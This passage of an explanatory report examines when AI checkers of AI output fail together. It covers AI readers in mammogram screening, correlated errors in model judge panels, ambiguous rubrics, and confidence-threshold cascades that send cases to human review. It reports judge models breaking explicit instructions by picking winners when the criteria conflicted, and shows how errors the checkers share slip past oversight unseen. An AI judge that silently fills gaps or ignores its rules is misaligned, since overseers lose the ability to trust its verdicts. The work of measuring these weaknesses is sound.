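Arbitration served its main purpose by raising specificity with AI from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared roughly 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. The final decisions were about as accurate as those from two human readers and met the study's preset standard for being no worse. But arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage on cancers that the original readers had missed. Between them, the human and the AI had recalled 32.4% of the women whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings, but after arbitration only 8.8% were recalled.

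Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. The original screening had found the cancer in 13 of these cases, it surfaced before the next screening in 28, and the next screening found it in the other 52. But arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. That is about 25 correct decisions to overrule for each incorrect one.

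Many of the 93 decisions are also defensible. The cancer's location was on record in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators were right to doubt those marks, even though the women did have cancer. In the other 48 cases, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer, though in 20 of these it had also marked areas without cancer.

The arbitrators could see earlier images, which the AI doesn't use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. Some arbitrators may have dismissed a mark because the area had not changed since the last screening. The system also showed the arbitrators the AI's marks without confidence scores. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a score for each mark, and raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

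Arbitrators dismiss early signs of cancer even when no AI is involved. Arbitration removed about 62% of the correct recalls for cancers that surfaced between screenings when both readers were human, and 73% with AI. Upholding a recall doesn't guarantee finding the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined such cancers in a Swiss screening programme. In 26.1% of the cases, radiologists had noticed something at the earlier screening and discussed it at a consensus meeting. They investigated about half of those cases further and found no cancer. Some of the 93 women might have had the same result if the arbitrators had recalled them.

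### Estimates without real arbitrators

Researchers often estimate the effect of an AI reader without having anyone arbitrate, so their estimates depend heavily on what they assume arbitrators would do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the London study, covers 115,973 women at five screening services. The AI alone flagged 25% of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings. Replacing the second reader with the AI would have cut screening readings by 46.4% and reader time by 32.1%, but increased arbitrations by 60.3%.

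Kelly and colleagues estimated that cancer detection would increase by 17.7%, but they counted detections before arbitration. Warren and colleagues used real arbitrators and found a small increase, from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers detected per 1,000 women, which was not statistically significant. The two studies covered different groups of women, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from arbitrators overruling the AI.

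An earlier simulation had the opposite problem, because the AI could never get credit for finding a cancer that both humans had missed. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used 275,900 past cases. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they used the original arbitrator's decision if there was one. Otherwise they used the second reader's decision, which agreed with the first reader's in those cases. The simulation was more informative about workload. Arbitrations rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, and human workload fell by 30% to 45%.

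Arbitrators' workload also depends on the threshold at which a checker flags a case, and a threshold that worked on old data may not work on new data. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 screening sites, using thresholds based on images from years earlier. At first the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers made the thresholds stricter, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been in use, a team of arbitrators sized from the old data would probably have had far more cases than expected.

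### AI as an additional reader

AI can also check cases that two human readers have already passed. People then review the cases the AI flags, but only where the normal process would have taken no action. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which used AI this way for 10,889 women in Aberdeen's live screening service. The AI was a different product from the one in the London study. Human readers and arbitrators made their decisions without seeing its output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recalling her, two or three senior readers looked at the case again, with the AI's marks.

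The AI flagged 1,345 such cases. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra step increased detection by about 10%. Four of the 11 women had already gone through ordinary arbitration and had not been recalled.

Readers settled 63% of the extra reviews within 30 seconds, including those of three of the 11 cancers. The timed reviews, with two or three readers present, took at most about 18 hours in total, based on the time bands that de Vries and colleagues report. In more than half of the dismissals, readers dismissed the flag because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. An AI system that could compare images over time might avoid many of those flags.

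The extra step required about 122 reviews for each cancer it found. Routine screening took about 205 first and second readings per cancer, so the additional reviews were a reasonable use of readers' time. They increased total readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. A stricter threshold would have reduced the flagged cases to 896 and the recalls to 45, but missed one of the 11 cancers. Another prospective study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a similar limit and sent a case to the radiologists' consensus meeting because of the AI only if the AI gave it a risk score of 10.

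GEMINI's gain in detection does not prove that an additional reader is better than a replacement. The senior readers had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer, which probably made them more willing to accept the AI's suggestions. GEMINI also lacks the London study's long follow-up, so some of the 1,290 women whom the senior readers did not recall may have had cancers that are still undiagnosed.

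The study's main design combines the two uses of AI. The AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first that no recall is needed, and it acts as an additional reader on cases that the normal process passes. De Vries and colleagues simulated the replacement and added the results of the live reviews. The combination found the same 11 extra cancers and left the recall rate almost unchanged. It reduced human readings by 31% if one person handled each additional review, 25% with two people and 19% with three. The simulation assumes that first readers would work the same way if they knew that the second reader was often a machine.

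## What disagreement between models does and does not reveal

If one checker accepts an answer and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, provided the question has a right answer. A designer can detect disagreement without knowing that answer, so disagreement is the natural trigger for human review. If the checkers in the running example make independent mistakes, the answers they disagree on are also far more likely to be wrong than those that both accept.

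*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) applies the idea to historical documents. Two models each read a field from an image of the page. The system accepts the readings if they match, and people settle any differences by looking at the image. The method assumes that two models failing independently will almost never produce the same wrong text. Agreement between accept-or-reject verdicts offers less protection than agreement between free-text readings, because two checkers that are both wrong about an answer always give the same verdict.

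Models often give the same wrong answer even when several wrong answers are possible. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit that queued cases for review where two models differed. It warns that agreement may overstate reliability because models share training data, and it still requires people to check medical and legal cases against the evidence.

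### What shared errors do to the running example

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same error. Suppose they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong answers, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same answers. The share that both miss is

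p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Each checker in the running example misses 20% of wrong answers, so the chance that both miss the same one is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the checkers are independent, they both miss 4% of the 500 wrong answers, or 20 a day. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%, or 60 a day. The same formula gives the share of right answers that both reject, using the 5% of right answers that each checker rejects in place of the 20% miss rate. The last column of the table assumes that the checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on wrong answers and also on right ones.

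| Per day | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the checkers disagree | 1,063 | 531 |
| Wrong answers among them | 160 | 80 |
| Share of disagreements that are wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong answers that both reject | 320 | 360 |
| Unflagged errors | 20 | 60 |

Two equally accurate checkers disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of cases, where p is each checker's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Compared with independent errors, a correlation of 0.5 halves their disagreements on right and wrong answers alike, so the share of wrong answers in the review queue stays the same. Reviewers who examine 500 disagreements find about 75 wrong answers in both cases, and see no sign that the number of wrong answers neither checker flagged has tripled. The designer might notice the shorter queue, but more accurate checkers would shorten it too.

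If the checkers' misses were correlated but their wrongful rejections were not, the queue would hold about 983 disagreements, of which 80, or 8%, would be wrong. A designer could easily misread that too, as a sign that the generator had improved.

Independence is an advantage only if the system reviews or withholds every answer on which the checkers disagree. The 500 daily reviews cover less than half of the 1,063 disagreements between independent checkers and leave about 85 wrong answers unreviewed. If the system released the unreviewed answers, users would receive about 105 errors a day, even if reviewers corrected every error they saw. With correlated checkers, users would receive about 65, because the reviews cover nearly all the disagreements and the checkers jointly reject 40 more wrong answers. If the system withheld the unreviewed answers instead, users would receive 20 errors a day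 with independent checkers and 60 with correlated ones.

If two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible, the second checker exposes only 40% of the first one's misses, compared with 80% if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims from five datasets were true or false. On average, disagreement between two models exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors.

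Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring it for each candidate pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

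Accuracy matters at least as much as diversity because it affects both terms of the formula. In the running example, lowering each checker's miss rate by a quarter, to 15%, would cut unflagged errors from 60 to 43, while lowering the correlation by a quarter would cut them only to 50.

Designers can expose some shared errors without ground truth by asking each checker about a claim and its opposite. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses shared errors when both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count. Gorbett and colleagues applied the test to models' text answers and corrected for a bias towards "yes". It detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. For a fuller measurement, people must check a random sample of the answers that every model accepted.

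### The effective number of votes

Adding checkers to a panel might seem to solve the problem. How much it helps depends on the effective number of votes, which is how many independent checkers would carry as much information as the panel:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · mean correlation)

Here k is the number of checkers, and the mean is the average error correlation across all pairs of checkers. The formula comes from survey statistics, where, for example, people from the same village tend to give similar answers. Averaging k votes divides the variance of a single vote by k if the votes are independent, but only by the effective number if they are correlated.

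Nine checkers with a mean correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five such checkers are equivalent to 1.95, and adding more can never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The two checkers in the running example are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes if their correlation is 0.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the 0.391 in a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests used datasets in which 100 people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as ground truth. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these datasets, in equal parts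 from those on which people agreed most, moderately and least. The fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
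| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a negligible 0.2 points. For six of the nine judges on that dataset, removing that judge alone would have improved the majority vote. However, using only the best judge requires ground truth to identify it.

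Disagreement still helped predict errors. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 MNLI items where the judges were unanimous, and on 63.1% of the 681 where they disagreed. Sending every disagreement to a person would have covered about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but the person would have had to read 68% of the items. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

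On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. Disagreement would have flagged these items, but a reviewer who picked one of the judges' answers would have been wrong.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. One estimated each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and another gave more weight to judges that had been more accurate against ground truth. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

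Using models from different companies did not make the panel's errors independent either. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the better judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Ten simulated human annotators, whose labels Kohli drew from the original 100, gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so their errors overlapped less than the models' did.

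Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the question is harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 79% on the hardest benchmark. Repeated answers from a single model can also be misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the trials on graduate-level science questions. The answer was wrong in 48% of those trials.

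*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes a more favourable view of agreement between models, but it also reports six problems on which all four models on a panel gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In two of the six, the models were right and the automatic marking had failed to recognise the form of their answer. A designer who investigates unanimous errors should therefore check the marking as well.

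### Limits of the formula

The effective number of votes depends on the average correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how often every checker fails at once. Suppose three checkers each miss 20 of 100 wrong answers, and each pair has four misses in common, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all the pairs share the same four misses, four wrong answers get past all three checkers, but if each pair shares a different four, every wrong answer is rejected by at least one checker.

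*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations predicted about 2%. The count is small, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction. A designer relying on the effective number of votes would underestimate how many errors such a panel leaves unflagged.

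The average can also understate a checker's usefulness. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra source of evidence may add little on average and still be valuable in the few cases where one vote decides the verdict. If the designer can identify those cases in advance, the extra checker needs to run only on them.

### Different kinds of judge, wrong in the same places

A designer might hope that checkers built in different ways would make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from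 seven benchmarks with human judgements.

The researchers then checked the three language models' verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half (50.3%) would have repeated it, judging by how often each language model gave the same answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

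Such errors are particularly harmful in a cascade, which passes on only the cases where its first stage has low confidence. A cascade that starts with Jev can be more accurate than the language model behind it only if Jev keeps enough cases that it gets right and the language model gets wrong, and there were few such cases. With the inexpensive language models as the second stage, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the thresholds using the human ratings. Pooling the judges' votes did not significantly improve accuracy either. The cascades' main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

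Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than mistakes by the models. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Kohli found that 36 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. Ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. But it does make it unclear whether a disagreement between models reflects a mistake or an ambiguous item.

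### Questions on which people also divide

Two checkers may disagree because one made a mistake, or because careful people applying the same instructions would disagree too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for the second cause in 14 political science studies that classify texts. The three researchers coded 100 texts from each study themselves and had 13 models code the same texts using the same written instructions.

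The models disagreed mostly on the texts that also divided the people. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more, two randomly drawn model verdicts on a text differed 7.5% of the time when the coders were unanimous and 25% when they were split. The other seven studies showed nearly the same pattern (8.5% and 24%). A group of 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models.

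Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the texts were ambiguous, because a hard question with one right answer can also divide careful people. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and the human coders and models classified the texts again. Agreement between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders had helped write the new instructions and had seen the texts before, which may explain some of the gain. But most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders than before, and they had only the new instructions to work from. Two of the smaller models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

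Stronger models can't settle a question that the instructions leave open. Of the 1,000 proofs in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three model judges all passed 45 that a human grader had failed, and all failed 76 that the grader had passed. GPT-5.5 re-marked 40 of the disputed proofs without knowing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 18 and the human on 22. Some disputes were about questions such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which depends on the competition's rules.

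### Open standards that agreement hides

An unsettled standard doesn't always produce disagreement. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one way in a few words. If the scoring rules reward options, costs, a clear choice and brevity without setting their weights, either reply can win. If options and costs count for 0.35 each and a clear choice and brevity for 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin.

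Pan and colleagues tested whether models notice such gaps. They gave six open-weight models the exact result on each of five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The models followed the rule perfectly when there was a clear winner or a tie. When the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model.

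Many of those choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. All 577 that did not change went to the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned choosing that way. This is a serious problem for review by disagreement, because if every checker fills a gap in the scoring rules in the same way, they all agree and nobody learns that the gap exists.

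Models that reason before answering followed the rule much more often, breaking it only twice in 9,720 trials. They can still fill gaps when the instructions don't forbid it. GPT-6.1-sol, when given the full responses and no guidance on trade-offs, named a winner in 176 of 400 trials with conflicting criteria. In 119 of those, it did not state the assumption its choice required.

### Whether models can settle contested cases

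In earlier research, models sometimes matched the combined human rating on contested items better than people matched one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this comparison can be unfair to the people. The earlier results may therefore be weaker support than they seemed for letting a model decide cases on which people disagree.

One dataset from He and colleagues contains 400 commit messages, the notes that developers attach to code changes. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the 200 most contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. But the median of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement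 was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead when they compared it with individual raters.

Selecting items on which the raters disagreed also distorts the comparison, since it guarantees that those raters agree poorly. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43. When the researchers put a human rater in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that person appeared to win by a similar margin, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

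These results remove a reason for thinking that models judge contested cases better than people do, but they don't prove that people judge them better. He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for such cases. The reviewer's job may be different in those cases, however.

### Correcting a case or deciding the standard

When a checker makes a mistake, the reviewer has to correct the case. That takes evidence, such as the source document or a test result, and enough time to use it. The reviewer's verdict affects only that case, and the designer can later compare it with ground truth.

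When the standard is unsettled, more evidence about the case won't help. Someone with the authority to do so has to set a rule, add it to the checkers' instructions and apply it to similar cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,063 daily disagreements in the running example were about whether an answer must name its source. Settling them one by one would take 40% of the review budget every day, and reviewers would probably settle them differently. A single rule might remove most of them from the queue.

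When checkers disagree about a case, their verdicts don't show whether one of them made a mistake or the instructions are unclear. A designer can find out by having two reviewers judge a sample of disputed cases separately, with the same instructions and evidence. A checker probably made a mistake if the reviewers reach the same verdict, but the instructions probably need work if the reviewers often differ. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample, then reviewing cases on which the models disagree and revising the instructions until that no longer helps. They would first exclude models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, because a weak model's disagreements may only reflect its limitations.

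That procedure still misses open questions on which the models agree. Pan and colleagues would have the checkers score each criterion, then use a fixed calculation to test whether every permitted set of weights gives the same winner. If the winner depends on the weights, the system can hold the case for a person or apply an additional, openly declared rule. One such rule limited each of four criteria to between 20% and 40% of the total weight. In a set of 30,425 comparisons scored by people, it settled 756 more than requiring the winning response to be at least as good as the other on every criterion. But in the added cases where the rater had an overall preference, the rule's winner contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the cases already settled.

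Even with a complete rule, people may disagree because they score the same criterion differently. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to each rater's own scores, and the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases. When they applied the rule to the average scores of three other raters instead, the result contradicted the rater's choice in 28.8% of cases. A designer who writes down the standard must therefore also decide whose judgements it should reflect.

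Some cases will remain ambiguous, and forcing each into one category can make the system's error rate look more certain than it is. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range by counting all the ambiguous cases first as correct and then as errors. If reviewers in the running example found 75 clearly wrong answers among 500 disagreements and could not settle another 40, the error rate in that queue would be between 15% and 23%.

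## Rules that decide which cases go to a person

Disagreement between checkers is a crude trigger for human review, because it needs at least two checkers and gives every disputed case the same priority. Most other rules start from an estimate of how likely a verdict is to be wrong. The simplest need only that estimate, the cost of a human review and the cost of a wrong verdict. More complex rules also need past cases with known answers, and some need a record of how well each reviewer handled those cases.

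### Weighing an error against a review

If reviewers never make mistakes, the value of a review is p · L − k, where p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, L is the loss from an error and k is the cost of a review. The system should then send a case to a person whenever the model's confidence, 1 − p, is below 1 − k/L.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies costs of this kind to content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or video breaks a set of rules. It estimates the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. A review costs about 64% as much as an error, so a case goes to a person when confidence in the model's decision is below 36%.

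A cut-off of 36% is odd for yes-or-no questions. If a "yes" has only a 36% chance of being right, "no" has a 64% chance, so the system can switch to "no" without paying a reviewer. At this price, a review makes sense only when there are more than two possible answers or when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

The 36% cut-off also assumes perfect reviewers, and the full formula gives a lower cut-off for reviewers who make mistakes. If reviewers fix 80% of errors and overturn 2% of correct verdicts, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a review is worthwhile only when confidence is below about 20%. If they fix less than 64% of errors, no review is worthwhile.

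Bachar and colleagues tested thresholds between 35% and 70% on held-out data instead of using the 36% cut-off, and the best was usually near 50%. Their cost formula probably explains part of the gap. It adds a cost for every error that goes out and subtracts the same amount for every error a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. With that formula, the break-even point is 68%.

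The double counting also inflates the savings. For GPT-4o-mini on text posts, the reported cost is $127 with no reviews and $38 with 148 reviews. The $127 covers 150 errors, or about $0.85 each, so a review should cost about $0.54. The 148 reviews alone would then cost about $80, more than the reported total of $38.

Their method of estimating p is more convincing. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether a verdict was right, using the probabilities the language model gave each possible answer, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the case inconclusive. For GPT-4o-mini, this method had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single measure. It escalated 148 cases, while the cheapest single measure escalated 331. The gains were less reliable on videos in 12 languages, where AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for one of the Gemini models.

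A cost threshold doesn't limit the length of the queue. If an error in the running example costs ten times as much as a review, every case with more than a 10% chance of error should go to a person. With independent checkers, that includes all 1,063 disagreements, about twice what the reviewers can handle. The designer can raise the assumed cost of a review until the queue fits, but only if the scores differ among disputed cases. If every disputed case has the same 15% chance of error, raising the assumed cost either leaves them all in the queue or removes them all.

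### A threshold with a guarantee

Models tend to be overconfident, so a cost threshold sends too few cases to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead sets the threshold using labelled cases. In the paper, models judged which of two responses people would prefer. On one benchmark, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of about 22 percentage points.

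The designer first chooses how much disagreement with people is tolerable, and how large a chance of breaking that limit is acceptable. Suppose both are 10%. The procedure is then:

1. Collect a calibration set of a few hundred cases with human verdicts, and record the model's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Among the calibration cases at or above it, count how often the model and the people disagree.
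3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which a count that low would still occur at least 10% of the time.
4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails and keep the one before it.
5. On new cases, accept verdicts at or above the chosen threshold and pass on the rest.

With n accepted cases, d disagreements and an acceptable failure chance δ, the bound is the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ d) ≥ δ. Here is an invented example with only three thresholds:

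| Threshold | Cases accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 7.6% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 9.1% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% | Fails |

The system would use 0.95. The observed rate at 0.90 is also below 10%, but it could easily be a lucky sample.

Testing thresholds from strictest to most lenient keeps the guarantee valid despite repeated tests. A designer who tried many thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed might choose one that passed by chance. Under this procedure, an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

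Strict limits require many labels. To guarantee a disagreement rate below 1%, still with a 10% chance of failure, the model must accept at least 230 calibration cases without any disagreement. A limit of 0.2% requires more than 1,150 such cases. In the running example, 0.2% is about the error rate among answers that two independent checkers both accept.

The method also works for a cascade. The designer sets a threshold for the cheapest model, then one for the next model using only the calibration cases that the first passed on, and so on. With three models, each is allowed a third of the 10% chance of failure, so the chance that any of them breaks the limit is still at most 10%. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the rates at each stage, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

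Any confidence score can go into this procedure, but a poor one leaves more cases undecided. Jung and colleagues gave the model examples of choices by several human raters and had it predict the verdict once for each set of examples. They used the average probability across the predictions as the confidence score. For GPT-4-turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 points to about 10.

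The results are now mostly of historical interest because the cascade used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, models from 2023 and 2024. On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63% of the cases and used GPT-4-turbo for fewer than a fifth of those. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about what one would expect with a 10% chance of failure. Setting GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed rate, without the upper bound, met the target in only 54% of splits.

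The cascade left the other 37% of cases undecided. If people had to settle the same share in the running example, they would review 3,700 cases a day, against a budget of 500. The guarantee covers the cases the models accept, but it doesn't limit how many they leave undecided.

The guarantee from Jung and colleagues covers agreement with human raters, not truth. If the model and most raters make the same mistake, that counts as a success. The guarantee limits the average rate of disagreement over all accepted cases, so the disagreements could be concentrated in one topic or group of users. New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and judging responses from others, and the guarantee held. A new product or a change in the instructions could be a much larger departure.

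People also disagree on some of the cases the cascade left undecided. On average, 82% of raters chose the majority answer on the undecided cases, compared with 90% on the cases the cascade decided.

### A newer cascade, ending in GPT-6

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage cascade with current models. The first stage is Jev, a decision model, and the second is GPT-6 Astra. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models repeated Jev's most confident errors. TypeSafe built Jev, while Li, Miao and colleagues are at Carnegie Mellon University and received API credits from OpenAI, which makes GPT-6.

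Jev judges each pair of responses twice, once in each order. The system averages the two probabilities and accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. With the threshold fixed in advance at 0.9, this cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. Its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and it cost 41% as much. The cascade could beat GPT-6 alone because Jev was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

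To set a threshold for a new kind of work, the designer runs both models on about 100 labelled cases. Each case scores −1 if the cascade turns GPT-6's right answer into a wrong one, +1 for the reverse and 0 if nothing changes. The rule picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

mean score − 1.645 · (standard deviation / √n) ≥ −0.02

so that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within two percentage points. In one set of 100 cases, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3. The rule moved up to 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing.

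The second result is less safe than it looks, because when no case changes, the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives zero uncertainty. An exact bound like the one in *Trust or Escalate* would still allow a loss of about 3 points after 100 cases with no change, and it would take 149 such cases to bring that below 2 points. The thresholds held up in a live test on 570 new pairs, where the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. But Jev alone got only 76.1% of those pairs right, so the cascade escalated 74% of them and saved only a quarter of the cost.

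More labels make the estimate less pessimistic, which permits a lower threshold. Li and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing labelled cases from 1,850 pairs in two benchmarks, one much harder than the other.

| Labelled cases | Median share escalated, one threshold | Chance of losing over 2 points | Median share escalated, a threshold per benchmark | Chance of losing over 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
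| 96 | 32% | 5.2% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 192 | 21% | 4.8% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 384 | 13% | 2.9% | 17% | 0.1% |

If people did the second stage and the running example behaved the same way, increasing the labels from 96 to 384 would shorten the daily queue from 3,200 cases to 1,300. The 288 extra labels would save 1,900 reviews on the first day. Setting separate thresholds for easy and hard work is an even better use of a small set of labels, because it reduces both escalations and the chance of a serious loss. The simulation is somewhat optimistic, since the test cases always came from the same pool as the labels.

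A confidence threshold cannot select the right cases for human review when confidence does not predict errors. When Jev checked general answers for made-up claims without any source text, its confidence detected its own errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). Its confidence was also less reliable when the wrong response had the more elaborate style (0.76, against 0.84 when the styles matched).

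The cascade has no human stage. The obvious way to add one, sending a case to a person when GPT-6 is also unsure, would miss many errors. On the easier benchmark, 41% of GPT-6's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9, as did 25% on the harder one. With a cut-off at that level, reviewers would see none of those errors, nor any that Jev had already made confidently.

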